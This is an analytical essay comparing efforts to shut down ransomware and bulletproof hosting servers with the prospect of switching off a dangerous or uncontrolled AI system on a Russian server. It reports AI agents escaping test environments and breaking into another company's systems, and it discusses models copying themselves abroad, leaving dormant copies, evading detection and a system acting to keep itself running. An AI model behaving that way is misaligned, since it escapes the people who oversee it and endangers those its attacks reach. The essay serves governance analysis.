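In March 2026 Virtualine began advertising an "additional protection plan" for customers who were the subject of an official request. It promised to move such a customer to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and restart the server there. It also claimed to ban child abuse material, yet prosecutors say it knowingly hosted a forum that sold such images. From January 2026 police in three countries, an American child protection organisation and a victim's lawyer sent complaints, but Virtualine kept the forum online and helped its operators build a second site. The US Department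 of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) acknowledges that Virtualine was still hosting the second site on the day of the announcement.

The department did not identify Virtualine's operators or announce any charges. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, warned that losing a domain makes a service harder to find but doesn't prove that its operators have stopped or that customers have lost their servers (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*).

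Virtualine received almost a fifth of the illicit money that TRM traced to bulletproof hosts in 2026. A Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments to the host, a sextortion scheme for nearly 17% and ransomware groups for nearly 5%. The ransomware customers included Qilin, INC and DragonForce. They could have relied heavily on Virtualine despite their small share of the payments, since a server costs very little compared with a ransom.

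On the day of the FBI's announcement, Dutch police seized about 50 servers from a data centre in the province of Limburg and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers of an unnamed bulletproof host. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed a connection with Virtualine. A connection is likely, because the FBI acted at the same time against suspects from the Dutch investigation. The customer information may prove more useful than the servers, because police will still have it after customers have replaced the servers, which they can do in days.

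### Coordinated takedowns: Operation Endgame

In Operation Endgame, European and North American police attack several parts of a malware business in the same week. Most of the targets are programs that break into a computer and then give other criminals access, often to install ransomware. Police hope removing these programs will stop attacks before any files are locked.

In the first round, in May 2024, police took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 domain names and arrested four people in Armenia and Ukraine. Europol listed ten countries where the servers were, including Ukraine and the United States but not Russia. A second round in May 2025 took down about 300 servers, and a third that November took down more than 1,000.

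A round in November 2026 targeted Gootloader. Its operators infected ordinary websites running the publishing software WordPress and pushed them to the top of search results. People who clicked on those results could get malware that led to a ransomware attack. Police took down 14 servers in the Netherlands, worked with foreign partners to seize 218 domain names, and cleaned 681 infected websites, according to the Dutch police announcement, Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). Cleaning the websites removes a route to victims that the operators cannot replace just by renting another server. They can still infect new websites, though, and it is too early to tell how long the effect will last.

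Some targets of earlier rounds came back within months. Researchers at the security company Netskope found Bumblebee, a target of the first round, in a new attack in October 2024, about five months after the takedown. Another security company, Zscaler, reported that DanaBot, a target in May 2025, returned with a new version after roughly six months. These cases suggest why police keep repeating the operation, but they don't measure its total effect, because researchers are more likely to notice programs that return than programs that disappear.

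### Sanctions: Aeza

Sanctions bar people and companies in the country that imposes them from doing business with anyone on a list. A listed hosting company can lose its banks, suppliers of IP addresses and upstream providers. Sanctions do not themselves disconnect any server, so their effect depends on what the suppliers do.

Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* reports that on 3 April 2025 Russian police detained several members of the Russian host Aeza, including two founders, over the drug market BlackSprut. Aeza stayed in business. When the United States sanctioned it three months later, the Treasury said that another part-owner was running the company in the founders' absence.

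The American sanctions of July 2025 covered Aeza Group, four of its leaders and two affiliated companies, according to Notebookcheck, a technology news site. ITPro's *A major ransomware hosting provider just got hit US with sanctions* reports that US officials accused Aeza of renting out servers for ransomware, drug markets, Russian disinformation and programs that steal passwords. The BianLian ransomware group was one of its alleged customers.

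Aeza's addresses soon began to appear elsewhere. Silent Push, a security company, traced some of them to a network whose identifying number dated from 10 July, less than two weeks after the sanctions. That network already had more than 2,100 addresses, which Silent Push considered unusually many for such a new network. The company thought Aeza might have rebranded.

Other companies also helped Aeza. Some of its addresses passed through Smart Digital Ideas, a Serbian firm whose owner turned out to be a German politician, according to Antipov (2026) of the Russian news site SecurityLab. Some later went to a company called Hypercore. In November 2025 the United States added more companies to its sanctions list for allegedly helping Aeza avoid the sanctions. The addresses had already changed hands in the four months since the sanctions on Aeza took effect.

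In October 2026 Qurium, the digital-rights organisation that had investigated the Doppelganger disinformation campaign, published *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, which traced the history of the IP addresses in Aeza's network, the routes that carried their traffic and the companies that controlled them. Aeza's main network had about 6,400 IPv4 addresses at the end of 2022. By September 2026 Aeza International and a related company, NetCrafters, were using more than 137,000, in 536 ranges, as SecurityLab reported. Qurium identified eleven legal entities that together held over two-thirds of the addresses.

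That is a twentyfold increase, but some of it came before the sanctions. Without a count from June 2025, we cannot tell whether the sanctions slowed Aeza's growth or briefly reversed it. Many of the addresses may have lawful users, and Qurium did not claim that all of them served criminals or that cyberattacks had increased. Its evidence better supports the narrower claim that the infrastructure stayed connected to the internet through changes of owner and name.

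Upstream providers made this possible by carrying traffic for addresses that now formally belonged to other companies. The German provider aurologic drew criticism for staying connected to Aeza International, which was under American and later British sanctions, according to Recorded Future. Aeza was not on the EU's sanctions list when the investigative site VSquare looked into it, so European providers could keep it as a customer, although American ones had to drop it. The European Commission declined to comment on whether it planned to add the company.

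Publicity had some effect before the sanctions. After Qurium and the German newsroom CORRECTIV exposed Doppelganger's hosting, several upstream providers voluntarily cut off the companies involved, according to Qurium. Qurium had also found that Doppelganger ran from European data centres, not Russian ones, with many of its malicious pages hosted in Germany. The hosts therefore needed European suppliers, but for most of them another supplier was available.

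The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, another Russian host, in February 2025 for allegedly supporting LockBit, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers that same week, as Martin recalls. Zservers had far less time than Stark to move those machines to another company. But the seizure, rather than the sanctions, took the servers offline, and the police could carry it out only because the machines were in the Netherlands.

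### How quickly do seized services return?

The best measurements come from a related trade. Sites known as booters charge as little as a few dollars a month for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after police seized the domains of many such sites. Some of the researchers had worked with the police before the seizures, testing the sites every week and ranking them by size.

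On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. Police arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. Police seized another 13 domains in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let visitors register and then warned them that the attacks were illegal.

The researchers hosted the page that visitors to the seized addresses saw, so they could count the visits. Removing automated traffic left 1.8 million sessions. They estimated traffic to other booters from a commercial web-statistics service, and took the number of attacks from three monitoring datasets totalling about 47 million records. They also collected the figures that booters published about themselves, and read forum posts and chat messages to see how users reacted.

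More than half of the sites from December returned, typically within a day, and all of those from May returned, typically within two days. But the replacement domains had 80–90% fewer visitors, even though they closely resembled the old ones.

Worldwide DDoS attacks fell by 20–40% after the December seizures, for about six weeks at most, and hardly changed after those in May. Some operators left the business, and users' messages suggested they felt less safe, so the campaign may have had effects that attack counts don't capture. An earlier seizure of 15 domains by police, in December 2018, had also reduced attacks for only a few weeks.

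A cheaper measure had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that warned people in Britain who searched for booters. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and apparently kept attacks on British targets from rising for six months, while attacks in other countries increased. The benefit disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

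Bulletproof hosting differs from the booter market in both its customers and its operators. Police believe that many booter users are minors, and a warning or a missing search result may be enough to put them off. A ransomware affiliate is more committed and probably already has the host's contact details on Telegram or a forum, so a host could keep more of its customers than the booters did. Booter operators also had more reason to quit, because many lived where police could arrest them.

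On the other hand, police seized the booters' domain names but left most of their machines alone. A host that loses hundreds of servers has to replace equipment, which should take longer than registering a new domain, and may lose its customers' data. Volosovik's service lost its owner but apparently not its machines, and two months later more than half of its customers' domains were still on known infrastructure. The six-week figure is therefore a rough guide for hosting, and a poor one when police take the hardware.

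### Hacking the servers

Governments also break into servers themselves, though they rarely discuss it. In 2020 President Donald Trump confirmed that the United States had carried out a cyberattack in 2018 on the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran online influence campaigns. According to American press reports, the attack disrupted the company for about a day around the midterm elections. In December 2021 General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said that the American military had acted against ransomware groups, but gave few details. Britain's National Crime Agency announced in February 2024 that it had infiltrated LockBit's systems and taken control of them. LockBit had a new leak site within a week, but it did not regain its former position. Such operations need no permission from the country where the server is, but that country may treat them as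 an attack, which gives governments a reason to use them sparingly and say little afterwards.

### Reaching a machine inside Russia

Hacking is the only one of these measures that acts directly on a machine in Russia. The clearest confirmed example is the Internet Research Agency case, where the goal was to silence the company briefly, not to put it out of business. The case is therefore weak evidence that a foreign government could keep a well-defended Russian server offline for months.

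Disconnecting a Russian machine from the internet can isolate it, but the machine keeps running. This was an option against the Russian Business Network, which had an Italian-owned upstream provider. A host that buys its connection from a large Russian carrier is harder to cut off, because that carrier also serves many lawful customers. Foreign networks can refuse the host's traffic, but each must decide to, and people inside Russia could still reach the machine.

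Seizing a domain has a similar limit. A state can take a Russian server's domain name if a cooperating country controls the registry, but anyone who knows another name or the server's numerical address can still connect. Russia controls names ending in .ru.

Police can seize machines only where the local authorities allow it, so Operation Endgame and the Stark and Zservers raids depended on servers in cooperating countries. These seizures still hurt Russian operators, who often rent servers in Europe. Servers there are close to many victims, and a company that blocks all Russian traffic will still accept connections from Frankfurt or Amsterdam. Seizures make those servers riskier to use, but they also give operators a reason to keep their most important systems in Russia, as Rustock's operators did after McColo.

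Sanctions restrict access to money, suppliers and foreign companies, so they could stop a server in Russia only if its operator depended on one of these and could not find a substitute. Aeza had a large international business and needed many foreign suppliers, but it found enough substitutes to keep its network connected. A server with a Russian owner, a Russian carrier and no need for foreign payments would have even fewer dependencies that sanctions could target.

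## How does a server running a dangerous AI system differ from a ransomware server?

A ransomware server and a server running an AI system both sit in a rack, draw power and reach the internet through a carrier, and Russian police could seize either one. But a ransomware server mostly stores stolen files, hosts a leak site or relays orders to infected computers, while the program that does the damage runs on the victims' machines. An AI server runs the model on its own chips, so it needs far more expensive equipment.

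Shutting down the server also has a different effect in each case. Files that ransomware has locked stay locked after its server goes offline. An AI model stops as soon as its chips lose power, but programs it has already started on other machines may keep running.

### Who controls the system

A government might run the system itself, for instance as a weapon. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe autonomous agents that would plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but thought separate AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack. They also argue that software, unlike a rogue physical weapon, does not run out of fuel and ammunition. This is less true of a large model, which needs working chips and a steady supply of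 electricity. A state would probably run the model in a government or military data centre, with no commercial host or reseller for foreigners to put pressure on.

Criminals might run the system on rented or hijacked machines. They could stop it but choose not to, just as a ransomware group chooses to keep its leak site online. If they rent the machines, they depend on much the same hosting chain as a ransomware group.

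The AI system may also be under nobody's control. This is called loss of control when regaining control would be very difficult or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate "bounded" cases, which people can contain with difficulty, from "strict" ones, which are permanent and as severe as human extinction. A request to switch off a server is useful only in a bounded case. The server's owner can still unplug it, but may not know what is running on it.

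In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, AI agents got out of their test environments and broke into another company's systems. Breaking into a system is easier than setting up a working copy of a large model there, so the July incident does not directly contradict the February assessment, but it does make that assessment look dated.

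### Memory and chips

A leak site needs little more computing power than an ordinary website, so a cheap virtual server is enough. A large AI model needs accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations at once. Most are graphics processors, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia. The model consists of numbers called parameters, which all have to fit in the chips' own fast memory for it to run at a useful speed.

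For a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the calculation is:

- memory needed: 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 GB
- memory in one server: 8 chips × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, and AI servers commonly have eight chips, for a total of 1,128 GB. One such server can hold the model and have 128 GB left for the text it is working on. The number of chips needed depends on how precisely the parameters are stored. At two bytes each, the model needs 15 chips and so a second server. At half a byte each, it needs four chips.

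Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives similar figures. The parameters of the largest downloadable models take up about 1,000 GB, and a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A country that cannot train such a model could still run one. Developers mostly keep the sizes of the most capable models secret, and these may be larger than a trillion parameters, but a model three times that size would still fit in a few servers.

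Suitable machines are available in Russia. The Russian cloud company Selectel lists the H200 and the older H100 for rent. Another Russian firm, Graviton, sells a server with eight accelerators that appear from their specifications to be H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm starts shipments of AI systems based on homegrown CPUs*. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so two of these servers could hold the trillion-parameter model.

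A thousand copies would need 8,000 H200-sized chips, and ten thousand would need 80,000. But each copy can work on many tasks at once, so one server could run dozens of AI agents, each attacking a different target.

### Russia's accelerator stock

Russia probably has between 10,000 and 50,000 accelerators suitable for large models, though this is a rough estimate because there is no public count. Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report. The best evidence is on parallel imports, meaning goods brought in without the manufacturer's consent. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites figures from the company Kodik that thousands of GPU servers arrived this way in 2024 but only tens in 2026. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 5,000 servers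 with four to eight chips each, the 2024 imports alone came to between 8,000 and 40,000 chips. Imports in other years and the supercomputers Russia built before the war would add to that total. But many of the imported chips may be too weak for large models. The most widely used GPU among Russian companies in one survey was the modest Nvidia A4000, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). Even 50,000 chips would be less than 1% of the seven million that Nvidia had shipped worldwide from its two latest generations by October 2025, a company figure cited by Epoch AI.

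On this estimate, Russia could run between 1,250 and 6,250 copies of the trillion-parameter model only if its accelerators did nothing else. A few copies would go unnoticed, but running thousands would take machines away from banks, search engines and government agencies, and that would require the state's consent or at least attract its attention.

Lost chips would also be hard to replace. Russia makes no advanced chips, and in October 2026 CNews reported that a government working group had proposed allowing foreign AI hardware even in critical infrastructure. Delivery of a GPU server by parallel import now takes six months, up from two. The head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, went to China in May to discuss buying Chinese chips, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*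 reports that Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, already has more orders at home than it can fill. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes an earlier Russian plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s, but the plan doesn't show how many chips Russia has.

Seizing or destroying AI servers could therefore have a longer-lasting effect than seizing hosting servers. A bulletproof host that loses 800 ordinary machines can rent others within days, but an operator in Russia who lost 800 eight-chip servers would lose 6,400 accelerators, a large share of the national stock by any of these estimates.

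### Outside connections

Criminals' servers are of little use offline, as spam botnet operators found when McColo lost its connection. An AI system can keep computing offline, but it needs a connection to hack foreign companies, and cutting that connection stops the attack. If a government is using the system to design weapons or develop a more capable model, much of the work can continue without a connection.

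An AI system that does need the internet may need very little bandwidth. If a model sends 100 words of instructions a second to a program on another machine, it uses less than a kilobyte a second, which an ordinary mobile phone connection could carry. The traffic could also pass through relays, as in fast flux.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists what an uncontrolled AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. A single server needs only the first three, and for offline work only a building and electricity. If the server were in Russia, the building and electricity would be under Russian control.

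Money is mainly a constraint on criminals, who have to pay for scarce chips every month. Sanctions or tracing cryptocurrency payments could make that harder. A state can use its own machines. An uncontrolled AI system would need stolen funds, a hijacked machine or an owner who is already paying the bills for some other reason.

### Power, purchases and traffic

An eight-chip server uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as four electric ovens. That is far more than a virtual server uses, but an ordinary commercial data centre could supply it without anyone outside noticing. A thousand such servers would need 10 megawatts, plus more for cooling. This takes a large building with its own power supply, and almost all the electricity becomes heat that the building must release. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size, but not what its chips were computing.

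Buying the hardware for a dangerous AI system leaves a better trail than renting a server for ransomware. Anyone can rent a virtual server from thousands of companies, but only a few manufacturers make advanced AI chips, and the United States restricts their export to Russia. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but they say that secure chips able to report their location do not yet exist even as working prototypes. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, which is a serious gap in Russia's case because so many of its chips arrived without the manufacturer's consent.

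Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to monitor. Monitoring helps against an operation running thousands of copies of the model, but much less against a single server in a small facility, which is enough to run it.

Ransomware operators also attract attention through their leak sites, and their hosts through advertising. An AI server needs no customers or public website. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the unusual data transfers that occur when an operator trains one model across several sites, though a skilled operator might disguise them. A finished model running on one server makes no such transfers.

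The company that rents out the server is best placed to detect the system, because it has a limited number of these machines and can see which customer is paying for each, though it may not know the customer's real identity. It can't see a system that runs on the operator's own hardware. A large AI operation is therefore easier to find than a ransomware host, but a single copy of the system may be harder to find.

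### Copying to another country

A model's parameters are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Sending 1,000 GB takes about two hours and 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, or about 13 minutes at ten. The file also fits on a portable drive that a person could carry across a border.

Ransomware is a much smaller program than an AI system, but a business that hosts it also has to move customers' data, blocks of IP addresses, domain names and contracts with carriers. An AI system has no customers to keep, so its operator would not need most of these.

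Finding a place to run the copy is difficult because the model needs another set of suitable chips, whereas a ransomware group can rent a cheap server almost anywhere. A Russian operator might look to Kazakhstan, where the financial company Freedom Holding is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest chips. The whole project will cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests more than half a million dollars per server. After Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres, Putin also signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. The drone threat gives ordinary companies a reason to move their computing abroad too.

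A copy of an AI system that isn't running needs only storage, not accelerators. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system could leave dormant copies behind and start again once the authorities relaxed their restrictions. Barnett similarly argues that because models are so easy to copy, a state may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted one, even when it has. Switching off a Russian server would stop the copy there but wouldn't show that no others existed.

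If the system is based on a model that anyone can download, copies already exist around the world. Seizing one server would stop one operator, much as arresting a ransomware affiliate does, but others could still set up the same model. If the system is unique and its operator has made no copies, seizing the server could end the danger. Investigators might not know which situation they were in.

### Proving which machine is responsible

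Ransomware often contains the address of a server it contacts, so researchers who obtain a sample can extract the address, contact the server themselves and see how it responds. Payments and account records can then lead to a person, as they did to Denis Obrezko.

An AI agent's victims may see only the last machine it used, perhaps a hijacked computer in a third country. The model could be running on a server several relays further back. Encryption would hide the content of its messages, and the server's chips would do the same kind of arithmetic whether the model was translating a manual or breaking into a power company. The best evidence, the logs and the model itself, would be on that server. A foreign government might therefore need Russia to inspect the server to get the evidence that would justify shutting it down.

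*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an off switch works only if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and stop it without creating a worse hazard. A server in Russia would obviously be hard to reach, but people would first need evidence that it was running a dangerous AI system.

Even a developer with full access to its own machines may take time to connect a breach to its own models. Hugging Face, the company whose systems the OpenAI agents entered, disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026. OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July, a day after its monitoring flagged unusual activity on its network. A foreign government investigating a server in Russia would not have the kind of internal records that OpenAI had.

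Meeting the standard of proof is likely to pose different problems depending on who controls the system. If a state runs it, that state already knows the truth, so the accuser has to convince other countries, possibly with intelligence it would rather keep secret. If criminals run it, their host could check the account. If nobody controls it, the machine's owner may be able to confirm the problem quickly by looking at what is running, provided that someone can find the owner and explain what to look for.

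### Speed

Russia's past actions against cybercriminals took between a week and seven months, while emergency plans for AI allow only hours or minutes to respond. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers tell the government about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI staff who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must pause its activity unless they find within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs for some accidents because those accidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

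| Case or plan | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| REvil | Biden–Putin summit on 16 June 2021 to the Russian raids on 14 January 2022 | 212 days |
| Media Land | Western sanctions on 19 November 2025 to the Russian court record of 30 April 2026 | 162 days |
| Cryptex | Western seizures to Russia's announcement of arrests, autumn 2024 | About a week |
| Proposed incident rule | Discovery of an AI incident to the developer's report | 24 hours at most |
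| OpenAI's procedure | Alert to a pause, unless staff find a false alarm | 30 minutes |
| Automatic cut-off | Warning threshold to shutdown | No wait for a human decision |

Even the Cryptex case took about seven times as long as the 24-hour limit and more than 300 times as long as OpenAI's half hour. The longer delays depend partly on which dates are used, but other dates would still leave them far above 24 hours. Counting from Biden's appeal to Putin on 9 July 2021 reduces the REvil delay to 189 days. The Media Land court record concerned an appeal, so the house arrest must have begun somewhat earlier.

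The two groups of figures measure different things, however. The Russian figures measure the time to arrests or court proceedings, which require evidence about people. Disconnecting a server could be much quicker, and there is no public record of how long Russia takes to do that after an urgent foreign request. The AI figures come from rules and proposals for organisations acting on systems they can already reach, such as OpenAI, which can pause its own agents without a foreign prosecutor's permission.

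Researchers also disagree about how fast an emergency would develop. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* warns that an AI failure could spread across networks in minutes, whereas industrial accidents usually unfold over hours or days. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expect loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. If they are right, a state that takes a week to act might still be in time, provided someone recognises the danger early. But Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency and warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

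Copying leaves less time to disconnect the server than either view of the emergency does. Sending a copy of the trillion-parameter model abroad over the one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours. If Russia took a week to disconnect the original server, as long as it took to act against Cryptex, more than 70 copies could be sent to storage elsewhere first, one after another.

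## Would a state that shelters ransomware also shelter a dangerous AI system?

A state's decision to shelter a dangerous AI system would depend heavily on whether it thinks someone controls the system. A ransomware gang can program its software to spare Russian computers, and Russian police can arrest the gang if it doesn't. Once an AI system is out of control, nobody can make it spare Russian computers. Russia's record is therefore a better guide to how it would treat a criminal's AI server than to how it would treat a system that nobody controls.

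Sheltering here means letting the system keep running after another government has asked the state to switch it off. The state can refuse openly or stall until the request no longer matters.

### Why a state might refuse

Russia might shelter a dangerous AI system because it could be useful to the state. On 26 November 2026 Putin told AI Journey, an annual conference run by Sberbank, that the countries leading in AI would become masters of the world, and added that he had said the same ten years earlier, according to the news site Infox (2026). A government that believes this has a reason to keep any capable system it finds, including one that criminals set up. Russian intelligence officers allegedly used the Yahoo hacker Alexsey Belan instead of arresting him. An AI system that breaks into foreign companies could serve many officers at once, and the FBI could not have it arrested abroad,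 as it could a hacker who travels to a country such as Thailand.

The officers could also arrest the criminals and keep the AI system for their intelligence service. Foreign governments might mistake this for cooperation, because the attacks would stop and someone would be in custody.

If an AI system attacked only Western companies, Russian police would have no local victims to answer to, as with most ransomware. Some officials might welcome the damage.

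Russia might also not believe the warning. At a meeting on cybersecurity in October 2026, Putin called for closer coordination between the security services and business. CNews placed the meeting in the context of "hybrid aggression" towards Russia. At the AI Journey conference, Putin said Russia must not end up where "they press a button on us and everything stops working" (Lenta.ru, 2026). He was arguing for Russian-made models, but an American request to switch off a Russian server is close to what he described. According to the state broadcaster RT (2026), he also said that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built.

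A Russian official who suspected that a warning was a pretext would be hard to reassure. A foreign government that lacked proof might ask to inspect the server, and an inspection could expose whatever else was in the building. Some Western strategists openly recommend pressing for access. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project gives a state leverage to demand inspections. The official could cite that argument to support the suspicion.

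Finally, a state can trade its cooperation for concessions, as Russia may have tried to do with the REvil arrests. An AI emergency would frighten other governments more than REvil did, so Russia could ask for more. But bargaining takes time, and Russia could risk the delay only if it expected the damage to stay abroad during the talks.

### Why a state might switch it off

The unwritten rule that ransomware groups spare Russians works because people enforce it. An uncontrolled AI system may have no instruction to spare Russians, or may get around such an instruction, and arresting its former operator would not change what it does.

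Malware has escaped its operators' control before. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that struck Ukraine in 2017. It spread from network to network on its own and reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. NotPetya was far simpler than an AI system, and it did little damage in Russia compared with elsewhere. But if the attribution is right, a Russian agency has already misjudged how far a program would spread.

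Russia's networks are also vulnerable. Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, said in November 2026 that cyber incidents had risen sharply in a "black October", according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026). He said that finding weaknesses now takes much less skill because AI agents find them as if on a production line. State systems therefore must be able to recover quickly when their defences fail. Late that month hackers broke into the systems of Rosstat, the national statistics service, and left a message in Belarusian with the logos of two groups hostile to the Russian government. The same groups had claimed an attack on the airline Aeroflot in July 2025.

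People carried out those attacks, and Kommersant does not report that they used AI against Rosstat. But a system that could break into a Western power company could probably break into Rosstat too. Putin seems to recognise the general danger. According to RT, he said at AI Journey that Russia's critical infrastructure needs protection from incidents involving AI.

An uncontrolled system would also be less useful to an intelligence service, because the service could not choose the system's targets or order it to stop. The service might still want to study it, but it could do that with a copy on an isolated machine, without a live system connected to the internet.

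One objection is that an uncontrolled system might spare Russia. Its operator could have told it to avoid Russian targets before losing control, and it might still follow that instruction. A system that acts to keep itself running would also have reason not to attack its host country, since that is the most likely way to get its power cut. But Russian officials could not tell from the absence of attacks so far whether the system would continue to spare Russia, and by the time they found out, it might have copies elsewhere.

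### A rule for the decision

These arguments fit into a simple rule. A state shelters the system when:

value of keeping it running + bargaining value of refusing > expected harm at home + foreign penalty

Expected harm at home is the chance that the system does serious damage in the state's territory, multiplied by the size of that damage. The foreign penalty covers sanctions, retaliation and sabotage, weighted by how likely they are. All the quantities are the state's leaders' estimates, which may be wrong.

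The numbers below are illustrative. They are in arbitrary units and come from no measurement.

| | Criminal-run system | Uncontrolled system |
|---|---|---|
| Value of keeping it running | 30 | 10 |
| Bargaining value of refusing | 10 | 20 |
| **Total for sheltering** | **40** | **30** |
| Chance of serious harm at home | 10% | 50% |
| Damage if it happens | 100 | 200 |
| Expected harm at home | 10 | 100 |
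| Foreign penalty | 15 | 20 |
| **Total against sheltering** | **25** | **120** |
| Decision | Shelter | Switch off |
| Chance of harm at which the decision changes | 25% | 5% |

With these numbers, the state shelters the criminals' system, because 40 is more than 25. It would decide otherwise if it thought the chance of harm at home was above 25%, for instance because the criminals had begun to rob Russian banks. Foreign governments could also change the decision by raising the penalty from 15 to over 30, but that would be difficult against a country already under heavy sanctions.

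In the table, the state switches off the uncontrolled system by a wide margin, but only on the assumption that it believes the warning. If it thinks there is just an 8% chance that the warning is true, and a 50% chance of harm in Russia if it is, the overall chance of harm is 4% and the expected harm is 8. Adding the penalty of 20 gives 28, which is less than 30, so the state shelters the system. It would switch the system off if it put the chance that the warning is true above 10%.

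So what matters most is whether Moscow believes the criminals will go on sparing Russians, if criminals run the system, or whether it believes the foreign government's warning, if the system is uncontrolled. Threats are therefore risky, because they raise the penalty but may also convince Moscow that the warning is a pretext. With an uncontrolled system, a small loss of belief can matter more than a larger penalty.

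The rule leaves out two things that could make sheltering more likely. First, Russian agencies have often worked against each other, so the state may not act as a single decision-maker. An officer whom the operator is bribing, like the FSB officer in Perm, gets the whole bribe and bears very little of the harm to the country. Second, there may be no decision at all. If the request sits unread for three days, the system keeps running in the meantime.

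If the state ran the system itself, its value would probably be much higher than 30, and the state would choose the targets. Asking for a shutdown would then be closer to arms control than to police cooperation.

### What Russia has said about uncontrolled AI

Putin spoke about the dangers of AI several times in the autumn of 2026, mostly about misuse and dependence on foreign technology. According to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), he said at AI Journey that as AI systems become more autonomous, AI could become "an even more powerful tool in human hands", for good or for harm, including in war. He was describing AI that people control.

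He came closest to the subject in another part of the speech. He said that AI with unlimited access to information systems can greatly magnify the effects of human mistakes and malicious acts, according to the news site Life.ru (2026). He added that incidents involving AI were already multiplying around the world, and called for better regulation and more attention to cybersecurity. His warning covers accidents as well as crime, but the mistakes he described are human ones, and he did not discuss a system that resists or evades its operators.

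On 1 October he had said that the world still has to learn to live and work with AI, according to the newspaper Vedomosti (2026). According to another Vedomosti report the same day, he also warned that advances in technology were raising the risk of general destruction. Such remarks suggest that he might take a warning seriously, but they do not commit Russia to anything. A leader who thinks AI is powerful enough to destroy everyone may want it switched off, but he may also want to have it for himself.

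None of this shows what Russia would do if another government reported an uncontrolled system on a Russian server. These speeches contain no promise to disconnect such a system. A public promise would be useful evidence, because Russia would lose some credibility by breaking it.

### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have at least announced a channel. After a summit in September 2026, Washington said that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a line of communication for AI incidents, Axios reported. The announcement gives each side a point of contact, though it doesn't show that the line works.

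Russia has taken part in one discussion at the same level. According to RT, Putin said on 19 November 2026 that he, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI at a three-way meeting that day. He said everyone had broadly agreed that certain uses of AI needed attention so that they would not create security threats. He did not mention a hotline, a contact point or a procedure. A short remark to journalists is weak evidence either way, and governments sometimes keep such arrangements quiet, so a channel may exist. The one channel known to have handled cybercrime, the working group created in 2021, closed after the invasion of Ukraine.

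Without a channel, an American official with an urgent warning would have to choose between an embassy, the Prosecutor General's Office and whatever personal contacts remained. Each could pass on a message, but it is much less clear that any of them could get a data centre's operator to act the same night. China might be able to help, since it now has a channel to Washington and Moscow is more likely to believe a warning from Beijing. But that would add a step, and Washington would have to convince China first.

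### What emergency plans say about a state that refuses

Most plans for a loss of control assume that the authorities can reach the machines the AI is running on. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out geopolitics, so the paper has no plan for a Russian refusal. But Gruetzemacher does acknowledge the choice a refusal would create. Because an AI system can establish itself in many countries, stopping it will require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

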